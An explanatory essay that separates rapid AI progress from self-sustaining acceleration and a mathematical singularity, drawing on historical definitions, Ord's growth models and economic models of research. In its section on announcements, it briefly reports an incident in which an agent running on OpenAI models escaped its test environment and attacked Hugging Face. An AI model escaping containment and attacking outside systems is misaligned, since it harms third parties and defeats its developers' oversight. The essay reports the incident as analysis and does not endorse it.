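# Is rapid AI progress the same thing as a singularity? How to tell fast improvement from self-accelerating improvement

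## What "singularity" means, and how it differs from fast progress

Rapid AI progress and a singularity are different things, and either can occur without the other. Rapid progress means that AI systems are improving quickly, for whatever reason. A technological singularity, in the sense closest to the mathematical term it is named after, is a process in which machines improve machines, each improvement speeds up the next, and growth approaches infinity at a particular date. AI companies can produce rapid progress for years without such a process by buying more chips and hiring more researchers every year. A self-accelerating process can also start too slowly for anyone to call it rapid.

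People confuse the two partly because the word has never had one meaning. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum that has debated the subject since the 2000s, gives it a range from a period of rapid change to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. In current debate it covers at least these four claims:

- AI systems are improving fast (rapid progress).
- AI systems help to produce the next AI systems (a feedback loop).
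- That help is strong enough to keep progress accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing (self-sustaining acceleration).
- AI capability is on a curve that passes every finite level before some finite date (singular growth, the mathematical singularity).

Claims of fast progress and claims of a singularity need different evidence. A new benchmark record is a reason to think that AI is improving fast, but it is almost no evidence of whether progress would keep accelerating if investment levelled off.

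### Growth rates, compute and elasticity

A quantity that grows 10% a year, say from 100 to 110 in the first year, doubles about every seven years. At 100% a year, it doubles every year, going from 100 to 200, 400 and 800. Both are exponential growth, in which the yearly increases get bigger but the growth rate and the doubling time stay the same. The useful test for telling self-accelerating improvement from fast improvement is whether the growth rate itself rises, or equivalently whether the doubling time shrinks. Exponential growth doesn't meet this test, even though people would ordinarily call it accelerating.

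METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the time horizon has lately doubled roughly every four months, up from a previous pace of every seven. Annual growth has therefore risen from about 3.3-fold to eightfold. If the measurements are right, progress on this measure has accelerated. But they don't show why, because a bigger budget and more capable AI helping with the research can shorten the doubling time by the same amount.

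Developers can get a better model by using more training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into training it, or by finding better methods. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute those methods need to reach a given level of capability. If an old method needs 1,000 units of compute to reach some level and a new one needs 250, algorithmic efficiency has gone up fourfold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700. That is a factor of about 2.5 each year if the gains came evenly. The distinction matters here because more compute mostly comes from outside investment and manufacturing, whereas better methods come from research, which AI might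 do.

The last concept is elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay the same. If increasing the number of researchers by 1% leads to 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries to researchers is 0.5.

Suppose AI helps researchers improve algorithmic efficiency, which in turn makes better AI possible. Efficiency starts at 100, and a fixed staff with fixed compute adds 10 points a year, so growth is 10%. When efficiency reaches 200, the same staff has better AI to work with. If they now add 20 points a year, growth is still 10%. If they add 14, growth has slowed to 7%, even though they add more points each year than before. If they add 40, growth has risen to 20% and will keep rising as long as the pattern holds. The elasticity of new improvements with respect to the existing level of efficiency is 1 in the steady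 case, about 0.5 in the slowing case and 2 in the accelerating case. AI can help the staff in all three cases, so knowing that researchers get more done with AI isn't enough to tell whether a singularity is coming.

### Which claims imply which

AI can improve rapidly without contributing much to its own improvement. According to Anthropic, humans drove every step of AI development for most of the field's history. The amount of code that each of its engineers merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, and before February 2025 its Claude models wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the company's code. AI improved very quickly during those years. Code is only part of AI research, so these figures don't show that AI contributed nothing to its own improvement, but people and chips clearly accounted for most of the progress.

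Progress can also be self-accelerating while it is still slow. Imagine a fixed group of researchers with a fixed set of machines whose rate of progress rises from 1.0% a year to 1.1% and then 1.2%, because each model helps a little more than the last. The acceleration is self-sustaining, but nobody would notice it for a long time.

The other claims can be ranked by strength. Singular growth that comes from AI's own contribution is an extreme case of self-sustaining acceleration, which requires a feedback loop. But the weaker claims don't imply the stronger ones. Cunningham and colleagues point out that most technologies arguably feed back into their own improvement, and that AI has done so for a long time. Steam engines, for example, pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, but this didn't lead to a singularity.

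Growth can accelerate without limit and still never reach a singularity. If a quantity grows by 10% this year, 20% next year and 30% the year after, and the rate keeps rising by ten points a year, the quantity is still finite on every date. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) records that the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones named the two cases in 2019. In a "Type I" growth explosion, growth rates increase without bound but remain finite at any moment, while in "Type II", output becomes infinite in finite time. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so a model with a singularity must stop being accurate before the date it gives, and singular growth is best read as a claim about the shape of the curve before that date.

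Predicting superhuman AI is also different from predicting self-sustaining acceleration, because the first concerns the level of ability AI reaches and the second concerns how its growth rate changes. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an explainer for the Future of Life Institute, notes that machines could overtake people gradually, one skill after another, without an explosion.

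### How the word picked up its meanings

In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The wording is Ulam's paraphrase of the conversation, not a quotation. In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. We can only guess whether either man had this technical meaning in mind, but it fits a breakdown of the familiar better than it fits a line shooting upwards. The passage is about rapid, accelerating technological change in general and doesn't mention self-improving machines.

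The idea of an intelligence explosion came from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), a chapter that later writers usually date to 1965, opens with the statement that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

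Good claimed that machines would design better machines in a feedback loop, and that this would lead to something like self-sustaining acceleration. He gave no growth curve and no date at which anything becomes infinite. His argument depends on his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the ability to design a better machine doesn't determine how much harder the next one will be to design. If improvements get harder to find fast enough, the explosion may not happen.

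Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made "the Singularity" a proper noun. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his own list of his writings, dates his first printed use of the idea to an opinion piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, gave a fuller statement. It predicted that the technology to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He read von Neumann as still talking about normal progress, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He thought it could arrive through AI, computer networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. Once it arrived, he expected it to create still greater intelligence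 "on a still-shorter time scale".

That is a claim of self-sustaining acceleration, and the shrinking intervals come close to singular growth. But Vinge called the process "an exponential runaway", and exponential growth has no mathematical singularity. In his account, the singularity is the point where the old models stop working and people before it can't foresee what comes after.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, connected the word "singularity" to trend lines in technology. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that technological change feeds on itself, so that capability grows exponentially and the exponential rate itself rises. *Reinventing humanity* (Kurzweil, 2006) defines the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and far-reaching that it irreversibly alters human existence. He expected growth to look vertical to an unenhanced human, but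 wrote in the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (extract on The Kurzweil Library's site) that the rates "will still be finite". The best-known singularity is therefore a claim of very rapid and still-quickening progress across technology as a whole, not a mathematical singularity. Money and people flowed into computing throughout the period his trend lines cover, so we can't tell from those trends how the technology would have progressed if those inputs had been held constant.

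Kurzweil also wrote of reaching the "knee of the curve", where the trend becomes explosive. A plain exponential has no knee, because the apparent bend depends on the chart's scale. It appears in a later year when the vertical axis covers a larger range.

By 2007 people were mixing up the different meanings of "singularity", which irritated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who did much to popularise the idea of self-improving AI. "Three Major Singularity Schools" (Yudkowsky, 2007) sorted the meanings into Accelerating Change (Kurzweil), the Event Horizon (Vinge) and the Intelligence Explosion (Good and Yudkowsky himself). He thought the modest versions of these ideas supported one another but the strong versions clashed. Strong Accelerating Change holds that technology follows smooth curves, so one can date future inventions with some precision. This conflicts with the Event Horizon,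 which holds that nobody can foresee what a smarter mind will do, and with the Intelligence Explosion, which holds that the old curves stop applying once smarter minds begin to do the research.

In his strong claim, Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Such a reaction grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate, as long as each step takes the same time. In his version, the growth rate rises because the steps get shorter once the designers run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. He also expected physical limits to end the process, so he was claiming temporary self-sustaining acceleration rather than singular growth in the strict sense.

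In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's passage into numbered premises. In the extracts that Cunningham gives, the premises are that there will be AI+ (AI above the human level), and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ (AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse). The conclusion is that there will be AI++. The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This gives a reason for the feedback loop to continue, but it includes no claim about how long each generation takes to build. Each generation could improve on the last by the same proportion and take just as long to build, in which case AI++ would arrive through steady exponential growth, with no acceleration in the growth rate.

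Some later definitions count any sufficiently fast growth as a singularity, whatever drives it. The economist William Nordhaus, for example, wrote in 2021 that he would count the Singularity as the time when economic growth crosses 20% a year.

### What counts as recursive self-improvement

People now often use "recursive self-improvement", or RSI, where they used to say "singularity", but the newer term's meaning is also unsettled. Cunningham and colleagues trace the phrase's popularity, and plausibly its origin, to Yudkowsky's extension of Good's argument. A 2026 METR research note by two of these economists finds that people agree only that RSI involves feedback from what models can do to how models improve.

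The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk and writers on LessWrong apply the term to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert, who works on open language models, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote *When AI builds itself* for Anthropic, use it to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy.

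In the loosest sense, a singularity requires only a feedback loop in which AI helps improve AI, and that already exists. Lambert's sense is close to self-sustaining acceleration, provided the rise comes from the feedback and not from growing budgets. Full autonomy is a separate matter from these senses. AI systems could run an entire research programme without people and still make slower progress over time because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Progress could also accelerate by itself while people still choose every experiment, if AI did the remaining work so well that the same headcount achieved a higher growth rate each year. Cunningham and colleagues object in particular to treating full automation of AI research as sufficient for acceleration.

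The same author may use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in more than one sense. In June 2026, the month of the Anthropic paper, Clark's newsletter distinguished a "maximalist" RSI, in which a system designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories begins to compound. Cunningham lists both. The technical literature uses the term even more broadly. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and criticized labels such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" for lumping together fundamentally different ambitions, from a model that revises its own answer to systems that carry out AI research. Revising an answer improves that answer, but it doesn't improve the model or make the next one easier to build.

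METR's two economists gave up on recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a technical term and instead ask how strong the feedback is, and whether it is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. That seems the right choice. "Intelligence explosion" would have been no clearer, because sources define it differently. Cunningham and colleagues use it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. The 2023 AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers, which Hastings-Woodhouse cites, used it for technological progress that becomes more than ten times faster in under five years because AI automates most research and development. In that survey, 53% of respondents gave such an explosion at least even odds. This doesn't show that they expected a mathematical singularity, because a speed-up of more than tenfold that then levelled off would also fit the survey's definition.

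### Announcements that it has begun

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post that begins "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." His evidence is more modest than that opening. He says scientists report that AI makes them two or three times more productive, and that AI researchers can use these tools to build better AI. He grants that this is different from a system that rewrites its own code autonomously, and calls it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Fortune (2025) also read him as describing researchers who use AI to help develop more capable AI.

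Altman's post supports a claim of rapid progress with a feedback loop, but nothing stronger. He expects the rate of progress to keep rising, but he gives no reason to think it would rise if OpenAI's budget stayed flat, and he counts investment in new data centres as one of the self-reinforcing loops. He also says the curve of progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve". That fairly describes an exponential, on which every moment looks like the threshold, and it counts against a singular point. His event horizon doesn't match Vinge's either. Vinge's was a limit on prediction, but Altman goes on to predict novel insights from AI in 2026, perhaps useful robots in 2027, and people still swimming in lakes in the 2030s.

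A year later, Altman dropped the qualifier. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on a podcast in July 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, *Fortune*). Musk posted nearly the same thing in reply to a message about recent AI advances. These included an incident that month in which an agent running on OpenAI models escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed that this was a singularity. The models had been pursuing a task that people set, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. In his view, a singularity would require AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself.

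The incident is serious evidence about what these models can do and how well their developer contained them, but not about whether AI capability would keep growing faster and faster with staff and compute fixed. Jackson's test doesn't answer that question either, because an AI with its own goals could appear during steady progress, and obedient tools could drive a self-sustaining acceleration.

Different definitions also explain an apparent contradiction between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in 2025 that recursive self-improvement existed in larval form. A year later, with far more capable models, Anthropic wrote of recursive self-improvement that "We are not there yet". Both statements can be true, because Altman was counting any useful feedback and Anthropic only full autonomy. Neither statement specifies how strongly AI progress speeds up further AI progress.

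## What the growth curves look like

Most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion build on one equation. Let A stand for AI capability on some numerical scale. Then

dA/dt = k × Aʳ

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and r is the elasticity from the previous section, which means a 1% rise in A raises dA/dt by about r%. Staff and compute stay fixed, so any change in speed comes from A.

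The earlier example started at 100 and rose at first by 10 points a year. With growth as a continuous process, four values of r give these results:

| r | Shape of the curve | A after 5 years | A after 9 years | Time each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Straight line | 150 | 190 | Twice as long as the last |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 156 | 210 | 1.4 times as long as the last |
| 1 | Exponential | 165 | 246 | The same as the last |
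| 2 | Hyperbola | 200 | 1,000 | Half as long as the last |

If r is below 0, the speed falls as A rises, so growth is slower than linear. As in the earlier example, the percentage growth rate falls when r is below 1, stays constant when r equals 1, and rises when r is above 1.

With r at 2, the first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half years and the third fifteen months. These times add up to less than ten years, however many doublings we count, so A passes every finite level before the end of year ten. On a chart, the curve bends up towards a vertical line at the ten-year mark, which is the mathematical singularity.

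In this equation every value of r above 1 leads to a singularity, but it can be a long way off. The waiting time is 1 divided by the product of (r − 1) and the starting growth rate. With a starting rate of 10% a year and r at 1.1, that is 100 years. If A started at 100, after ten years it would be 287, compared with 272 under exponential growth. Measures of AI capability are too rough to detect a gap of about 5%, so a decade of data could look exponential even if growth were heading for a singularity.

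### Faster than exponential, but not singular

In the equation above, all growth faster than exponential is also singular. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord showed in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this is due to the equation's particular form and isn't true of growth in general. He starts by letting the speed of improvement be any function of capability, f(A), instead of a power of A.

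Growth is then super-exponential if the percentage growth rate, f(A)/A, eventually passes every fixed level. Whether it is also singular depends on how long the whole climb takes. At level A the speed is f(A), so a small climb of dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up all the small climbs gives

time to reach infinity = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

There is a singularity only if this total time is finite, and it occurs when that time has passed. The speed f(A) must also stay above zero throughout, or A stops growing. For f(A) = A² and a start at A = 1, the total is exactly 1. For f(A) = A, each doubling takes the same time and infinitely many are needed, so the total is infinite and there is no singularity.

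Ord's main example is f(A) = A log A. Its growth is super-exponential because the growth rate, log A, rises by about 0.69 every time A doubles. A process that starts at 10 reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and a 21-digit number after three, but it remains finite on every date.

Counting doublings shows why. The growth rate rises in proportion to the number of doublings so far, so the time for each new doubling shrinks roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of these fractions grows past any finite number, because 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than a half, as do the next four terms, the eight after those, and so on. So although the doublings keep getting shorter, infinitely many of them would still take infinite time.

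A small difference in growth rate can determine whether growth is singular. Growth at the rate A log A is not singular, nor is growth at the faster rate A log A × log(log A), but growth at the rate A × (log A)² is. Singular growth also isn't always fast. A table in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes the rate eᴬ, for which A lags behind every hyperbola with the same end date until the last moment, but still reaches infinity.

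One objection is that a real process is very unlikely to land in such a narrow zone. Economists already call exponential growth a "knife-edge" case because it needs r to be exactly 1, and A log A looks like an even narrower case. Ord replies that this objection assumes the formula Aʳ and treats r as a random number. If we don't know the formula, A log A has some chance of being right. It could arise, for example, if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's output rises with the logarithm of their total number, because they learn a little from one another. He concedes that the zone is still narrow, and that a process in which ideas get harder to find could easily fall out of it.

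Ord later found that Kurzweil had already argued for this formula, and for the same reason, in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Kurzweil liked it because it has no vertical line, and he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

### A round of feedback takes time

In the equations so far, any gain in A immediately raises the speed of improvement. In practice, developers have to build a new method into a model, train the model and deploy it before it can help them find the next method.

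Ord compares this with a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are short enough for a smooth curve to describe the rising volume well, but a step in AI development can last months or years.

He calls the length of a step the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. An earlier forum post, *Why AI may not foom*, had used the same quantity to object that comparing self-improving AI to a chain reaction gives little idea of the time scale for AI. In a reactor, the number of further fissions each fission causes determines whether the reaction grows, but how fast it grows also depends on the time between one fission and the next.

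Suppose each round takes one year and adds A² to A, starting from 1. If the feedback were immediate, A would reach infinity after one year. With yearly rounds, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 at the end of year five. The growth rate rises from 100% in the first year to about 180,000% in the fifth. There is still no singularity, because only finitely many rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true for any other rule that keeps each gain finite, and for any loop whose rounds never get shorter than some fixed minimum, even one second.

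AI research doesn't happen in neat rounds, since companies develop many improvements at once and adopt them at different times. Ord therefore also considers a smooth version, in which the speed of improvement depends on capability a fixed time ago, say six months. This can't produce a singularity either. For the first six months, the speed depends only on levels that A had reached before the start. Those levels are finite, so A gains a finite amount. The same reasoning applies to each later six-month period, so the delay rules out a singularity whether or not progress comes in steps.

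A singularity is possible if the rounds keep getting shorter. Ord's theorem gives the exact condition. Capability has a singularity if, and only if:

- the generation times of all the rounds, added together, come to a finite total; and
- the gains from all the rounds, added together, pass every finite number.

If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so the total gain by then is finite. If the gains have a finite sum, A never rises above a certain level, however many rounds there are. If the times have a finite sum and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date, and A passes every level before that date.

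He calls the requirement on the times the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve completing infinitely many steps. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet it because they add up to 2. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on fail it because their sum grows without limit, which is also why A log A has no singularity.

Huge gains can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. Ord illustrates this with two extreme processes, to which we can add some numbers by starting each at 1 and giving the opening round one month:

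- In the huge-gains process, round n takes 1/n months and multiplies A by 2 to the power A. After four rounds, just over two months in, A is a number with 620 digits. The process never has a singularity.
- In the tiny-gains process, round n takes 1/n^1.01 months, which is very slightly less, and adds only 1/n to A. After four rounds, again just over two months in, A is about 3.1. The process has a singularity about 100 months after the start.

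The tiny-gains process is the singular one, although the huge-gains process would look far more explosive for years. A curve's steepness is its rise divided by the time the rise takes. If every rise is finite, the steepness can become infinite by a fixed date only if those times shrink towards zero, as they do in the tiny-gains process.

### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published a simple model in 1985 in which each round of improvement is shorter than the last. As Ord retells it, AI does all the work needed to sustain Moore's law, the trend of computing speed doubling at regular intervals. Each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the AI researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months. The doubling times add up to four years, after which the model gives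 infinite computing speed and infinite AI labour.

Moravec showed in 1999 and 2003 that the researchers' speed doesn't have to double each time. It only has to rise with the square of the generation number, so that the second generation works four times as fast as the first and the third nine times as fast. If the first round takes two years, all the rounds together then take about 3.3 years. A speed that rises only in proportion to the generation number isn't enough, because the rounds then shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their total grows without limit.

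Both models leave out most of what makes chips hard to improve. Ord points out that sustaining Moore's law has taken more and more researchers and capital, and that factories take time to produce each new generation of chips. If each improvement takes more work than the last, the rounds shorten by less than they would from the researchers' speed alone, and might not shorten at all.

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered a similar loop in which AI systems cut the time needed to train their successors. They didn't suggest that these cuts could continue forever, and Ord expects training time to reach a minimum.

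### Three processes compared

The difference between singular and fast growth is easier to see in three processes that start out alike. In all three, each round of feedback doubles capability, and the first round takes four months.

- **Steady:** every doubling takes four months.
- **10% shorter:** each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the times are 4 months, 3.6, 3.24 and so on.
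- **4/m:** doubling number m takes 4/m months, so the times are 4 months, 2, 1.33, 1 and so on.

| Process | Time for ten doublings | Doublings completed by month 12 | By month 24 | By month 36 | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 40 months | 3 | 6 | 9 | Never |
| 10% shorter | About 26 months | 3 | 8 | 21 | Month 40 |
| 4/m | About 12 months | 10 | 226 | 4,549 | Never |

The steady process is exponential. The other two are super-exponential, but only the 10% process has a singularity, because infinitely many doublings would take a total of 4 divided by 0.1, or 40 months. The doubling times of the 4/m process add up to four times the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which grows without limit. Its curve is close to the one that A log A gives.

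The 4/m process, which has no singularity, grows by far the fastest at first. After a year it has multiplied capability about a thousandfold, while the other two have multiplied it eightfold. It is still far ahead less than ten minutes before the end of month 40, when it completes its 12,366th doubling and the 10% process has completed fewer than 120. The 10% process overtakes it only in the final instant, by completing thousands of doublings in far less than a second.

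No laboratory could do that. Suppose, more realistically, that a round can never take less than one month. The 4/m process reaches this minimum after four doublings, in month 9, and the 10% process reaches it after fourteen, in month 31. From then on both double once a month, and neither has a singularity. The 4/m process stays about a year ahead for as long as the doublings continue. It would therefore leave less time to prepare, even though only the 10% process would have a singularity without the one-month minimum.

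### What a rising growth rate can and can't show

In these three processes the generation time and the doubling time are the same, because each round doubles capability once. In general they differ, and Ord stresses the distinction. The average doubling time within a round is the length of the round divided by the number of doublings, so it can shrink because rounds get shorter or because each round produces more doublings.

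Suppose each round of a feedback loop takes four months, but the first round multiplies capability by 2, the second by 4, the third by 16 and the fourth by 256. The average doubling time halves every round, from four months to two, then one, then two weeks, much as it does in Solomonoff's model. But every round still takes four months, so there can't be a singularity. The recent fall in the doubling time of METR's time horizon, from seven months to four, is therefore not enough to show that the feedback loop is getting shorter.

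In Ord's version of the earlier pattern, capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. It follows roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and reaches about 1,300 times its starting level after one year and 3 trillion times after two. This growth never produces a singularity, and in the long run it is even slower than growth under the A log A equation, because its growth rate rises only with the square root of log A. Ord shows how easy the pattern is to misread, since someone who had learned only the equation with Aʳ would conclude that r was above 1 and that a singularity was coming.

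Finite data can't show whether growth is singular unless we assume a formula. The integral and the theorem both depend on how growth behaves at all higher levels of A, so a process can look singular for a while and then slow down, or look ordinary and then speed up. Ord accepts an elasticity above 1 over some range as limited evidence for an explosion. He also wants to know how the elasticity is changing and how far the generation time can fall, which is why he suggests that AI companies report it. The choice of scale for A can also make the same progress look exponential or linear.

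### From the equations to a real explosion

Ord isn't sure that anyone who works on these models believes capability will literally become infinite. The philosopher Nick Bostrom included a model with a singularity at 18 months in his book *Superintelligence*. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to a critic of the book, Bostrom described his equations as "intended for illustration only". The model assumes that intelligence is equally hard to improve at every level, and he wrote that this would stop being true near the physical limits of information processing, "if not sooner".

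A model that predicts infinite growth can still be useful before it breaks down. Exponential models also break down eventually, since no animal population can double for ever. Biologists correct for this by adding a term that is negligible at first. With a ceiling of K, the speed of growth becomes kA × (1 − A/K). This is 1% slower than an exponential at 1% of the ceiling and 50% slower at half the ceiling. Growth stops at the ceiling, which produces an S-curve. A hyperbola could likewise describe AI progress well for a short time, but over a very large range of capability, before failing.

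Ord thinks that a minimum time for each round of improvement could end the acceleration well before capability reaches a ceiling. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades, and a better method for a model's main training run takes months. Other rounds take only seconds, as when an AI agent rewrites its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Ord argues that these fast rounds don't get around the minimum, because they improve only a small part of the whole system. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold while the underlying model stays the same would probably make some gains and then stop improving.

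If the generation time has a minimum and each round multiplies capability by a constant factor, an explosion would go through four phases:

- **Human-speed exponential.** People do the research, and capability doubles at a steady rate.
- **Acceleration.** AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate rises. Growth is super-exponential in this phase only.
- **Machine-speed exponential.** The rounds can't get any shorter. Capability again doubles at a steady rate, but a much faster one.
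- **Plateau.** Capability approaches a ceiling and growth dies away.

Suppose each round doubles capability and AI cuts the length of a round from twelve months to one. Growth then rises from twofold a year to about 4,000-fold a year and stays there until the ceiling begins to slow it. In this scenario, self-sustaining acceleration is a temporary stage between two periods of exponential growth. The growth rate would also rise more slowly towards the end of that stage, so no single super-exponential formula would fit all of it.

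The phases depend on the constant factor, which Ord calls "quite plausible" but doesn't derive from data. If each round only added a fixed amount, capability would rise in a straight line once the rounds stopped getting shorter. If the difficulty of finding improvements rose quickly enough, capability might never accelerate.

A single jump in speed can also look like acceleration. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) defines accelerating progress as each increment of capability arriving more quickly than the last. OscarD, a forum commenter, objected that the definition doesn't specify how many increments have to do so, and that a one-off speed-up makes at least one increment arrive faster. The objection is sound. If AI made all research ten times as fast and then helped no further, a trend that had doubled every year would double about every five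 weeks. The growth rate would jump once and then stay at its new level.

Ord warns that even this plain tenfold speed-up could be dangerous, because each year would bring as much progress as a decade does at the human pace. AI safety research might not keep up, and neither might AI companies' decision-making or society's ability to understand and respond to what those companies release.

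## When feedback is strong enough to sustain acceleration

The exponent r in the previous section's growth equation combines all the effects of existing capability on the speed of further improvement, and some of these effects work against each other. As methods improve, researchers have more to build on but fewer easy improvements left to find. Better AI can also do part of the research and earn money to buy more chips. To judge whether r is above 1, we need a model that separates these effects. Economists had developed most of such a model long before anyone applied it to AI.

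### Ideas get harder to find

Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers would grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this didn't fit the record of the industrialized countries, and proposed a modified model. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives a simple version of it:

dA/dt = k × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

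Here A is the stock of ideas, which for AI we can read as algorithmic efficiency, L is the number of researchers, and k is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers find improvements only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements of a given percentage get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

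growth rate = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls as A rises.

Computer chips are the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, a steady growth rate of about 35% a year. But by the end, chip companies needed 18 times as much research effort per doubling as in the early 1970s. Jones converts this into a β of about 0.2. The elasticity of new improvements to existing ones, 1 − β, was therefore about 0.8, just short of the 1 required for steady growth with a fixed staff. For the US economy as a whole, he gets a β of about 3 if λ is 1. The elasticity is then −2, and the growth rate that a fixed research workforce can produce falls to an eighth with each doubling of productivity.

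More researchers can make up for this. In Jones's model, growth settles at λ times the growth rate of research effort, divided by β. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold over four decades, or about 7% a year, and dividing 7% by 0.2 gives the 35% annual growth that the chip industry achieved. So the rapid progress of Moore's law depended on continued growth in an outside input, research effort.

Chip development also had a feedback loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites chips as an earlier technology that helped to improve itself, because better chips run better chip-design tools. Chip companies had those tools throughout the period and still needed 18 times the effort.

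### Adding AI to the research

Cunningham and colleagues start from Jones's model and add AI capability, which depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute. Human researchers and AI both work on new algorithms. With staff and compute fixed, existing algorithms affect the search for new ones in two ways. The direct effect, also in Jones's model, is that existing ideas help or hinder the search for more. The second effect, which Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop, is that better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms.

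To get the strength of a path, we multiply the elasticities of its steps. To get the loop strength, we add up the paths.

Suppose a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency makes AI 0.8% more capable, and each 1% of extra capability speeds up the discovery of new improvements by 0.5%. The core loop then has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. If the direct path adds another 0.5, the total loop strength is 0.9. Algorithms keep improving, but every doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 7%. Cunningham and colleagues call this "fizzling out".

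Now suppose AI becomes somewhat more useful in research, so that 1% more capability speeds up discovery by 0.7% instead of 0.5%. The core loop rises to 0.56 and the loop strength to 1.06. At a loop strength of exactly 1, growth would be exponential. At 1.06, every doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 4%, and the acceleration sustains itself. A modest change in how useful AI is to research therefore determines whether the growth rate rises or falls.

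The direct path has a strength of 1 − β, so the loop strength is above 1 whenever the core loop is stronger than β. If improvements in a field got harder to find as slowly as they did for chips, a core loop of 0.2 would be enough. With Jones's β for the US economy, the core loop would have to exceed 3. The same AI could therefore set off a self-sustaining acceleration in one field but not in another.

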